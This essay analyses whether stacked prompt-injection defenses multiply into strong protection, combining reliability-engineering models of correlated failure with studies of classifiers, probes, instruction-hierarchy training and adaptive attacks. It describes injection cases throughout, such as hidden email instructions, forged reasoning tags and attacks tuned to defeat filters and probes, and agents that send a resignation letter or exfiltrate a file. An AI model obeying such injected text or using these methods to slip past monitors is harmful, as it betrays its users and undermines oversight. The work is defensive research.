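# Whether layered prompt injection defenses compound into strong protection

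## What a layered defense against prompt injection consists of

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, in which an attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in content that the model reads while working for somebody else, such as a web page, an email or a calendar invite. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it against Bing's chat assistant and other systems. Its list of likely targets included personal assistants that read email, look up private data and send messages.

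Such an assistant is an agent, a language model that can take actions through tools, for example by sending email, browsing or running code. Prompt injection can therefore make it take harmful actions as well as give bad answers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example from the company's own tests of its browser agent. The test attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

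Developers protect agents with several defenses at once. A layer is one of these defenses, and it can stop an attack by itself on the paths it covers. A defense stack is all the layers of one system, in the order they run. No developer claims that any single layer is reliable, so an agent's protection depends largely on how well several unreliable layers work in sequence.

### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

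Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models allow no equivalent fix. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all enter the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which the model predicts the next token. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that an outsider can manipulate it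 to misuse.

Developers use special tags to mark which text comes from the user, which comes from a tool, and which is the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to give each its proper authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these labels survive inside the model. They wrapped identical pieces of web text in each of the tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded the text. Because the text was the same under every tag, the classifier could only learn the tag's effect on the activations. Then they wrapped real user messages in the tag for tool output, the same tag that would surround a command hidden in an email. The classifier still gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88%, and "tool" never got above 20%, because the models went by how the text sounded.

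In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the injected command succeeded 2% of the time when it registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. Ye and colleagues probed four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the largest models are equally vulnerable.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user, acting as the attacker, gets a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse, such as a recipe for a drug. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim and the attacker is a third party. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* also bases its definition on these roles. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, complained in 2024 that people keep using it when they mean jailbreaking. His test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus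 Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, is whether an application combines trusted and untrusted text. Ye and colleagues, however, count a jailbreak as prompt injection if it imitates a more privileged role.

The distinction matters because several experiments on stacked defenses used jailbreaks, and only some of their findings should carry over to prompt injection. Ye and colleagues found that text forged to pass as the model's own reasoning works for both. In chats, it got harmful answers from GPT-5 family models 17 to 52% of the time. With an agent, it raised the rate of theft of the secret file to between 56 and 70%, compared with 0 to 2% for a plain injected command on all models but one.

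A filter can catch a request for a drug recipe by its topic, because the request looks bad whoever makes it. An injected instruction to forward invoices is harder to catch this way, because it is wrong only because of who asked. But an injection usually has to end in an action, and ordinary code can block that action.

### One email and five layers

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize their unread mail and list whatever needs paying. The assistant can read the mailbox and send messages. One unread email from a stranger contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward all of the user's invoices to an outside address.

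The first layer is usually an input classifier, also called a guard model, which scans incoming content for injected instructions before or while the agent reads it. It could flag the hidden line and keep the email from the assistant, as the classifiers described in Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) do for Gemini. The classifier has fewer signs of an attack to detect if the attacker replaces the hidden text with a routine note from "accounts". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that filters usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind, because catching them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

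If the email gets through, the model reads it. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to rank instructions by source and to treat retrieved content as data. If the training works, the assistant keeps summarizing and may mention that one message contains an odd request.

Suppose it does not hold, and the assistant prepares to send the invoices. An output check examines what the agent says or proposes to do before it takes effect. The check now has a specific action to examine, a message with forty attachments to an address the user has never written to, during a task that called for a summary. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes such checks as gates, in which a detector gives a verdict and the software running the agent uses it to block or correct the output.

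A sandbox or permission limit restricts what the agent can reach. Summarizing mail doesn't require sending any, so the developer can turn off the sending tool for this task. Then, even if the model follows the malicious instructions in the email, it cannot send the invoices. Popa (2026) recommends this for a nearly identical case in *AI Security Lecture 4*, part of a Berkeley course. This protection does not work when the task itself needs the dangerous tool. Her example is a user who asks the agent to buy the burger a friend was emailing about, which requires access to both email and payments.

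The last layer is the confirmation dialog, where the user must approve or reject sending forty invoices to the address shown. A user who reads the request will reject it, but the dialog adds no protection if the user approves it without reading.

### Kinds of layer and kinds of failure

A learned layer uses a trained model to make its decision, so it errs at some rate and its input can fool it. A fixed-rule layer uses ordinary code or system configuration, such as a sandbox, a pattern match or an allowlist (the only recipients the agent may write to). An attacker can rephrase an email to get past a pattern match, which is why David C warns against relying on filters for phrases like "ignore previous instructions", but rephrasing can't add an address to an allowlist. Rules like the allowlist fail when the code has a bug, when the rule leaves a path uncovered, or when the harm lies within what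 the rule permits. The last happens in another of Popa's examples, where the user wants the best burger under $20, the payment tool is rightly on, and the agent buys a $100 burger from the attacker's shop.

In the invoice example, the classifier and the trained model are learned layers, and the switched-off sending tool is a fixed rule. The output check can be either a second model that judges whether the action fits the request or a few lines of code that compare the recipient with the address book. The dialog is harder to classify. A person decides, but in the design Popa describes, the agent judges whether an action is sensitive enough to ask about, so a learned component controls whether the person sees the question. Others group the layers slightly differently. Popa separates reasoning-based from system-level defenses and counts the human among the latter, while *AgentSys* (2026) uses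 three groups and separates model hardening from detection of bad content.

A layer's miss rate is the share of attacks in a given test set that it lets through. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal against the system tested. If a classifier passes 10 of 100 malicious emails and the model follows the instructions in 2 of those, the classifier's miss rate is 10% and the attack success rate against the pair is 2%. A false alarm is a block or warning on harmless content, such as a request for the March invoices from the user's real accountant. False alarms limit how strict a layer can be. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless mail will hold back two messages a day from someone who receives 200, and each further layer adds its own false alarms.

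A miss rate always belongs to a test set, and an attacker is free to ignore the test set. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defense and changes the attack to suit it. The program that found the resignation-letter attack works this way. It proposes an injection, a simulator returns a full record of how the agent would react, and the program revises and tries again before it commits to a final version. (It also sees the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders, so it has an easier time than a real attacker would.)

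*The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper summarized by Willison (2025) in *Prompt injection*, shows how much it matters whether attackers adapt to a defense. Its fourteen researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored attacks to each of twelve published defenses against prompt injections and jailbreaks. Most of these defenses originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against one filter, PIGuard, the success rate rose from 0% with fixed attacks to 71% with adapted ones. The team tested the defenses individually, so the results don't show how well several would work together.

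### Whether the layers compound

Companies that ship agents argue that layered defenses do compound, at least in the sense of making attacks harder. Google writes that its layers push attackers toward methods that are easier to identify or need more resources, and OpenAI similarly describes making exploitation more difficult. The invoice email makes the idea plausible, because what helps an attack past one layer may hurt it at the next. The email's text should not look like a command if it is to pass the classifier, but it should be clear and authoritative enough for the model to obey. An attacker who manages both still needs the agent to write to an unknown address without triggering the output check.

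Willison's *16 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* (2026) reproduces a table from Anthropic's May 2025 documentation of its Claude Opus 4 model. In a test of computer use, the model alone prevented 71% of prompt injections. Added safeguards raised this to 89%, cutting successful attacks from 29% to 11%. The model is now old, and the test used prepared scenarios, so the improvement may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the safeguards.

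Willison's reply to the 89% figure was that one attack in ten getting through is "still really bad". In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) argues that a motivated attacker will find any way past the guardrails that exists, however obscure, and worries that "defense in depth" creates a false sense of security. This objection is separate from the concern that layers may not fail independently, and it applies even if they do.

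The other objection is that the layers don't fail independently. A guard model is often related to the model it guards, and Popa describes classifiers that are smaller versions of it. She also notes that an AI critic, a second model that watches the agent's actions, reads the same untrusted text as the agent and can be compromised by the same injection, although she expects it to be somewhat more robust because security is its only job. Ye and colleagues found that models judge the source of a text by how it sounds. If guard models do this too, an email that the agent mistakes for the user's words may well mislead the guard as well. This is an inference, since they did not probe guard models.

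OpenAI's experience could support either side. Filters usually miss well-developed attacks, but most of the known attempts to extract secrets from ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. If these were the same attacks, the model's refusals would be making up for the filters' misses. OpenAI does not say that they are, and its count excludes any attacks it never noticed.

There is less disagreement about fixed rules. David C wants designers to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model, and OpenAI also wants systems that limit the damage when manipulation succeeds. The dispute is mostly about what a second or third learned layer adds to the first. It can't be settled for stacks in general, because the answer depends partly on the inputs and the attacker. A stack may stop every email in an archive of old attacks and still fail on one written to defeat it. An attacker may send a single email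 without knowing the defenses, or may have a copy of the whole stack and a thousand tries.

The number of layers that apply also depends on the harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, from October 2026, describes a real case reported by the security company Barracuda. A hidden block in an invoice email contained instructions for the summarizing assistant to add a fake priority item changing a vendor's payment details. The assistant sends nothing in this attack, so switching off its sending tool does not help and no confirmation dialog appears. The employee makes the payment. A stack with five layers against the theft of invoices has perhaps three against a false summary. A stack's protection is therefore best measured by the share of attacks that lead to each harm, given the attacker's knowledge and number of attempts.

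## When the failure rates of layers multiply and when they do not

The usual argument for stacking layers is that their miss rates multiply, which is true if the layers fail independently, meaning that a miss by one layer doesn't change another's chance of a miss. In that case, an input classifier and an output check that each miss 10% of malicious emails would together let through 1%, and a third layer with the same miss rate would reduce this to 0.1%. If the layers tend to miss the same emails, the joint miss rate (the share of attacks that every layer lets through) can be several times higher.

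### The joint miss rate of two layers

Suppose a tester runs two layers on the same attacks and, for each layer, lists a 1 for every miss and a 0 for every catch. The averages of the two lists are the layers' miss rates, p1 and p2. Multiplying the lists attack by attack gives a 1 only where both layers missed, so the average of these products is the joint miss rate.

For any two lists of numbers, the average product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how much the lists rise and fall together. The covariance is the correlation φ times the two standard deviations, and a list of ones and zeros with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Therefore:

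joint miss rate = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

The failure correlation φ is 0 when two layers miss attacks independently and 1 when they miss exactly the same attacks. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, the fraction that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.09φ. That is 1% at φ = 0, the product of the two miss rates, and 4.6% at φ = 0.4.

The identity is exact, but only for layers that judge the same input side by side. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that deployed layers run in sequence, so an earlier layer can change what a later one receives. In the invoice example, the output check judges a proposed action, so it has nothing to judge when the classifier blocks an email. To use the identity there, a tester has to turn off the classifier's blocking, let every attack run to completion, and treat the whole attack as the shared input.

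A pair of layers can't miss more attacks than its better layer does alone, however strongly their misses are correlated, because an attack has to get past both. This also limits φ. If one layer misses 2% of attacks and the other 20%, the pair misses at most 2%, and φ is at most about 0.29. At that maximum, the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one misses, although a φ of 0.29 would be only a moderate correlation for two equally good layers.

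Short of that extreme, a correlated layer still helps, and how much depends on how often it catches attacks that the other layer missed. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and φ = 0.4, the second misses 46% of the attacks that got past the first, compared with 10% if they were independent. Adding the second layer therefore cuts successful attacks by a factor of 2.2 instead of ten, which may still be worthwhile.

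### Why separately built layers fail together

Layers can fail together because they share a part, such as the same underlying model. They can also fail together without sharing a part, because some attacks are harder to catch than others.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out for redundant programs. Engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote, in the hope that each team would make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee considered all the programs that such teams might write and defined θ(x) as the share that fail on input x. Later authors call θ(x) the difficulty of x.

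If two programs are random draws from this population, they fail independently on any particular input, and both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will come next, so the failure rate of the pair is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

joint failure rate = (average θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the failure rates gives the square of the average. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult (ignoring inputs that never occur). So even perfectly separate development produces independent failures only when difficulty doesn't vary, which is hard to believe of any real task.

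Suppose a system has two defense layers, and 10% of attacks are hard to detect, such as routine-looking notes from "accounts". Each layer misses 90% of these hard attacks but only about 1.1% of the easy ones, such as hidden lines that order the assistant to ignore its instructions. Each layer therefore misses about 10% of all attacks (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.011). If the layers fail independently within each group, about 8% of all attacks get past both layers (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, plus a negligible share of the easy ones).

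The layers in this example don't influence each other, but a miss by the first still makes a miss by the second more likely. Nine in ten of the attacks that get past the first layer are hard ones, which the second layer will probably miss too. Adding more layers of the same kind doesn't help much either. A third lowers the joint miss rate to 7.3%, and ten layers together still miss 3.5% of attacks.

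*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with rarer failures. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and both programs in a pair fail on 0.37%. That is roughly 110 times the rate of about 0.0034% predicted by multiplying.

The solution is to combine layers that are weak against different attacks. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to programs written by different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The variance in the formula then becomes the covariance of the two functions, which can be negative. In the email example, suppose that 10% of attacks are still hard for each layer, but a different 10%. Each layer alone still misses 10% of attacks, but the pair misses about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% expected if the layers failed independently.

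Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They expected different methods to do better than identical ones but to remain positively correlated. They also warned against choosing a second method just because it differs from the first. A second layer that fails on quite different attacks can still be the worse choice if it fails on far more of them.

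### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986. Twenty-seven students, nine at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California, each wrote a program from the same specification. The programs read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that a shared set wouldn't filter out mistakes the programs had in common.

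Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on one million random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, too large to plausibly be chance. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

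Programs from both universities failed together, so the shared mistakes did not come from students being taught at the same place. About half of the faults involved more than one program. In one case, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did, so using both would have protected against this fault no better than using the second alone. The students also gave Knight and Leveson very similar answers about which parts of the problem had been hardest, which fits the difficulty model.

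The experiment used short programs for a single problem, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson left open whether the result extends to other programs. They also didn't conclude that redundancy was useless. Littlewood and colleagues report that when the 27 programs vote in groups of three, the groups are on average about ten times as reliable as the single programs. Some groups, though, were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so anyone relying on a particular group would have had to test it.

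### When the common cause is an attacker

Attackers look for inputs on which the software fails, unlike radar echoes. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the difficulty model to systems under attack. Their main example is a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for signs of an attack. The covariance formula stays the same, but θ(x) is now the probability that a detector misses attack x. They expected each detector's miss rate to be higher than the failure rates in the software experiments, because detectors miss attacks through the limits of their methods as well as through bugs.

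An attacker can be a common cause, a single condition that makes several layers fail together, and how much this matters depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini consider an organization with several servers. Each server adds work for an attacker who has to guess a separate strong password for every one, but an attacker who finds a back door that all the servers share can break into the rest with almost no extra effort.

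The attacker also controls which attacks arrive, and so controls the weights in every average. Littlewood and Strigini therefore want miss rates by type of attack. Suppose a classifier and an output check have these miss rates on two kinds of email, and that their misses are independent within each kind:

| | Blunt hidden command | Routine note from "accounts" |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier misses | 2% | 80% |
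| Output check misses | 20% | 10% |
| Both miss | 0.4% | 8% |

In an archive where 90% of the emails are blunt commands, the classifier misses 9.8%, the output check misses 19%, and both miss about 1.2%. Multiplying the two overall rates would give 1.9%, but the actual joint rate is lower because each layer is strong where the other is weak. If an attacker sends only notes from "accounts", the joint miss rate rises about sevenfold, to 8%, although neither layer has changed.

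Littlewood and Strigini also give a cautious bound that doesn't require the layers to fail independently within each attack type. It is the average, over the expected mix of attacks, of the better layer's miss rate against each type. For the archive this comes to 2.8%, well below what either layer misses alone. For an attacker who sends only notes it is 10%, the highest value for any mix of these two types. That limit depends on how finely the tester has sorted the attacks. If some notes are much harder to catch than others, the attacker can send only those, and the miss rate may exceed 10%.

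Designers should therefore make each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others, an approach Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity. The two detectors with the highest overall scores can make a worse pair than the best detector and a mediocre one with different weaknesses.

### Counting the layers that a stack is worth

A joint miss rate of 4.6% could come from two good layers that overlap or from two weaker ones that don't. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, separates these cases with a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would produce the joint miss rate actually observed:

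multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p1·p2). If the failures multiply, the result equals the real number of layers. For two layers that each miss 10%, the cases so far come out as follows:

| How the two layers fail | φ | Joint miss rate | Equivalent layers |
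|---|---|---|---|
| On exactly the same attacks | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| Both find the same 10% of attacks hard | 0.79 | 8.1% | 1.09 |
| Moderate correlation | 0.4 | 4.6% | 1.34 |
| Independently | 0 | 1% | 2 |
| Each finds a different 10% hard | −0.09 | 0.2% | 2.68 |

The minimum value is 1 only when the layers have equal miss rates. In general, it is ln(p) / ln(g), where p is the miss rate of the best layer and g is the geometric mean of all the layers' miss rates. For two layers that miss 2% and 20%, the minimum is 1.42, so a value of 1.5 would mean they overlap almost completely. Yang therefore reports the minimum next to every value, and also rescales the result so that 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence.

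The measure does not account for how many attacks each layer misses. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks count as 2 and together let a quarter of the attacks through. The moderately correlated pair in the table counts as only 1.34 but lets through less than a fifth as many. Yang gives the same warning about a rule layer that was nearly independent of AI judges (language models that approve or block an agent's actions) but missed about half of the attacks in a domain its rules did not cover.

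Reliability engineers usually describe shared failures with a different number, the beta factor. Common-cause failures are multiple failures with one shared cause, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that they matter because they can defeat redundancy. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from such a cause and therefore take out its partner too. For two identical components that each fail with probability p, the simplest version of the model gives:

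joint failure rate = β·p + ((1−β)·p)²

If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million demands. If 10% of each pump's failures instead come from a shared cause that disables both (a β of 10%), they will fail together about once in 10,000 demands, and nearly all of these joint failures will come from the shared cause. Making each pump's independent faults rarer would barely help, so the engineer has to remove the shared cause or add a pump that isn't exposed to it.

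Beta rises as components overlap more, while the number of equivalent layers falls. The 4.6% pair has a β of about 0.43. Beta doesn't directly measure how many equivalent layers a stack has. Engineers often estimate β from a checklist on design and operation, whereas Yang's number requires a measured joint miss rate. The model behind β divides failures into shared and private ones, which suits a power cut that stops two pumps better than it suits emails that vary in how hard they are to judge.

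### Average failure and the worst case

All the quantities so far are averages over a collection of attacks. Yang states that his figures describe the collections he tested, with no attacker adapting to the layers. He adds that a reading near 2 gives no assurance against an attack aimed at the inputs that both layers miss.

An adaptive attacker needs only one input that gets past every layer. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of the attacks in an archive of 10,000, and their misses are independent. About 100 attacks then get past both, and an attacker who learns which ones they are can send one of those. If the layers always give the same verdict on the same text, it will get past both every time until the defender changes something. The 1% joint miss rate is correct for the archive, but it understates this attacker's chance of success.

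How hard it is to find an attack that gets past every layer depends on what the attacker can learn from a failed attempt, such as which layer stopped it, as well as on how rare such attacks are. Similarly, a random guess has a one in 10,000 chance of opening a four-digit combination lock, whoever makes it. But a thief who can only try the handle may need thousands of attempts, while one who can feel a click at each correct digit needs at most 40.

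The search can also be harder than you would expect from the separate miss rates, because an attack may have to meet conflicting requirements to pass different layers, as the invoice email did. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the example of a filter that blocks improbable strings of text. A prompt written to pass it will be fluent, but fluency doesn't help it get past a guard model that judges its meaning. An attacker might therefore find it easy to write a separate prompt for each layer but struggle to write one that beats both.

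Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three measurements. A tester can attack each layer separately, with prompts written for that layer, and check whether the same harmful requests get through. The tester can also give both layers identical prompts, as the correlation identity requires, or attack the assembled stack, as attackers would in deployment. The paper shows that results from the separate attacks don't bound the joint miss rate on identical prompts, and that neither measurement predicts how the assembled stack will perform. Only an attack on the whole stack measures its resistance to an adaptive attacker, and the result applies only to attackers no better than the tester.

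A test with no joint misses has the same limitation. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that about 4,600 tests without a failure are needed for 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, if the tests resemble real use. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs. When an attacker chooses the inputs, even a very long record without failures supports a claim only about the kinds of attack that were tested.

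### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is one minus the chance that they all fail:

1 − (1−q)^n

At a joint miss rate of 1%, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt, or at the 15th if the joint miss rate is 4.6%. Cutting the joint miss rate tenfold means the attacker needs roughly ten times as many attempts, which is a serious obstacle if each attempt costs money or risks exposure and a small one if a script can send thousands of emails.

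This formula also assumes that repeated attempts succeed or fail independently of each other, which can be false even when the layers fail independently. A classifier that always returns the same verdict on the same email will block the hundredth copy if it blocked the first. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse an injected instruction once and follow it the next time. Resending the same email can therefore give an attacker another chance against the model, but not against such a classifier.

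The difference is large when attacks vary in difficulty. In the earlier example, the layers jointly miss 8.1% of attacks because the same 10% are hard for both to catch. If each attacker knows only one technique, and 10% of attackers have one that produces hard attacks, nearly all of that 10% will have succeeded after 100 attempts each. Only about 1% of the others will have. Overall, 11% of attackers get through, whereas the formula with q = 8.1% gives more than 99.9%.

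An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts, because q rises from one attempt to the next. The formula is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what real attackers achieve. It assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, so a measured curve of successes against attempts is better evidence where one exists.

### False alarms add up

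Yang notes that misses and false alarms combine in opposite ways. An attack succeeds only if every layer misses it, while a harmless message runs into trouble if any single layer objects. If the layers have false-alarm rates f1, f2 and so on up to fk, and their false alarms are independent, the stack's rate is:

1 − (1−f1)(1−f2)…(1−fk)

Five layers that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages together flag 4.9% if their errors are independent. The user with 200 emails a day would then get about ten interruptions instead of two. In practice, some layers, such as a confirmation dialog, don't run on most messages. When every layer judges the same unchanged message, the combined rate is at least the highest individual rate and at most the sum of all the rates. Overlap helps here because layers that flag the same harmless messages cause fewer interruptions in total. However, adding an identical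 layer changes neither the number of false alarms nor the level of protection.

Real stacks can do worse than the formula predicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven jailbreak defenses and found that the stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with 60% estimated from the separate layers. This is likely because some of the layers alter the prompt or add text to it, so later layers received different input than when they were tested alone. The figures come from jailbreak defenses around a small open model and don't carry over to email assistants, but a similar interaction could occur in any stack whose layers rewrite their input.

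False alarms also limit how many layers a developer can usefully add. If users will tolerate a total false-alarm rate of 1%, five independent layers can have only about 0.2% each. The developer therefore has to make each learned layer flag less, which usually raises its miss rate. Five lenient layers should be compared with one strict layer that has the same total false-alarm rate. If the five tend to miss the same attacks, the single strict layer may let fewer through.

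## How the learned layers work and how each one fails

The formulas for combined failure represent each layer only by its miss rate. How far an attacker can raise that rate depends on the layer's inputs and decision method.

### Input classifiers

Most input classifiers are small language models trained on harmless text and known injections. They give each piece of incoming text a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. If the score passes a threshold, often 0.5, the surrounding software withholds the text or stops the agent. Other classifiers are general-purpose models prompted to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the text contains an injection. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Chrome's classifier, which checks every page the agent sees while the main model plans its next step. The classifier blocks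 actions based on content it has flagged.

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the study of twelve defenses that Willison summarized, measured both effects on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, banking, Slack and travel software. With no classifier, an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its users' tasks, and a prewritten attack succeeded 30% of the time. The PromptGuard classifier hardly changed either number (72% and 26%). PIGuard stopped every prewritten attack but cut task completion to 39%, a loss of almost half the agent's useful work that a comparison of miss rates alone would not show.

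False alarms are one reason to split the classifier into two stages. A fast filter scans everything and sends only suspicious items to a slower check, such as a second language model that takes about a second per item. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes this as the arrangement in deployed systems. The pair counts as one layer because the miss rates don't multiply. The slower check never receives what the filter passes, so an attack gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage independently misses 5% of attacks, together they miss 9.75%. The false-alarm rates do multiply, because both stages have to flag a harmless message before it is blocked.

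The fast filter can be a probe, a simple classifier that works on the agent's internal activations instead of the text. These activations are long lists of numbers that the agent's neural network produces for every token as it processes an email. A linear probe takes one such list, from the last token before the agent's reply, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The agent computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs such probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

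A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the injection. The usual training set contrasts the moment just after an agent reads an injection with the other moments of the same run. Kale and Vishwanath found that seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of the text could separate these moments almost as well as the probes did. They then tested the probes at the same moments of the same conversations, but without the injection. At the default threshold, the median probe across six open models flagged 80% of these clean copies. It also flagged 98% of harmless notices with the same formatting as the attacks.

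Adding harmless cases like these to the training data cut the two rates to 17% and 11%. With a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs, the improved probe still caught a median 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, so the probe and the agent rarely failed together on these attacks. The figure fell to 82% in applications absent from the training data. In those applications, the probe caught only 58% of injections written as plain text at the default threshold.

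*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a related weakness in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Those trained on short inputs did not generalize to long ones. If prompt injection probes share this weakness, an attacker who controls a web page can easily exploit it by making the page longer. Kale and Vishwanath did not test the probe against attackers who know about it, and they note that such attackers can optimize their text until the activations look harmless.

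Text classifiers can miss injections written in ordinary prose. In one injection that got past Protect AI's classifier, Nasr and colleagues' attack program invented a company policy that required the assistant to log a rescheduled meeting by deleting a temporary file. OpenAI says filters usually miss this kind of lie. A threshold strict enough to catch it would also flag many real office memos.

### Marking and training inside the model

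The early defenses changed only the prompt. Developers put delimiters around tool outputs, told the model to ignore any instructions in them, or repeated the user's request afterwards. Nasr and colleagues tested two of these defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Prewritten attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but an automated search for better wording succeeded in at least 95% of cases against both. A typical successful injection presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help much against this, because the attacker's task appears to be part of that request. Spotlighting seemed to help one model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, where the search succeeded in 47% of cases instead of 75%.

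Instruction-hierarchy training changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in 2024 and trained GPT-3.5 to rank system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's current version of the rule, which adds a rank for application developers between system and user. The rule starts with every possible response and goes down the ranks, keeping only those that satisfy the instructions at each rank. The model should ignore any instruction that would leave no responses.

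Taken literally, this rule only resolves conflicts. A user's request to summarize the mail doesn't conflict with a planted instruction to forward the invoices, since the assistant could do both. To reject the injection, the model also has to learn that tool outputs carry no authority of their own. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that this is the default in OpenAI's published rules for its models. It also explains that the software around the model determines the apparent rank of each piece of text. If that software labels a stranger's text as a user message, even a perfectly trained model is likely to obey it.

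Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on tasks that a few lines of code can grade, such as never revealing a certain PIN. For each task, an attacking model writes a message meant to make the trained model break the rule. The attacker tests the message and revises it based on the grade, within a fixed budget. The trained model then answers the final version several times, and reinforcement learning strengthens the answers that follow the rule. The attacks get harder as training goes on because the attacker always targets the latest version of the model. Some tasks penalize the model for refusing harmless requests that merely look forbidden, since it could otherwise score well by refusing too much.

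The team then paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success. The attackers beat the original GPT-5 Mini on 36.2% of tasks and the trained version on 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained version (an average of 52, versus 33). These tasks tested rule-keeping, like the PIN example, so the 11.7% doesn't measure how often someone could hijack an email assistant. On a fixed set of agent injections from OpenAI, the share the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%, but on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2 it rose only from 88% to 91%. When Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack the finished one, the attacking model's success rate started low and gradually climbed.

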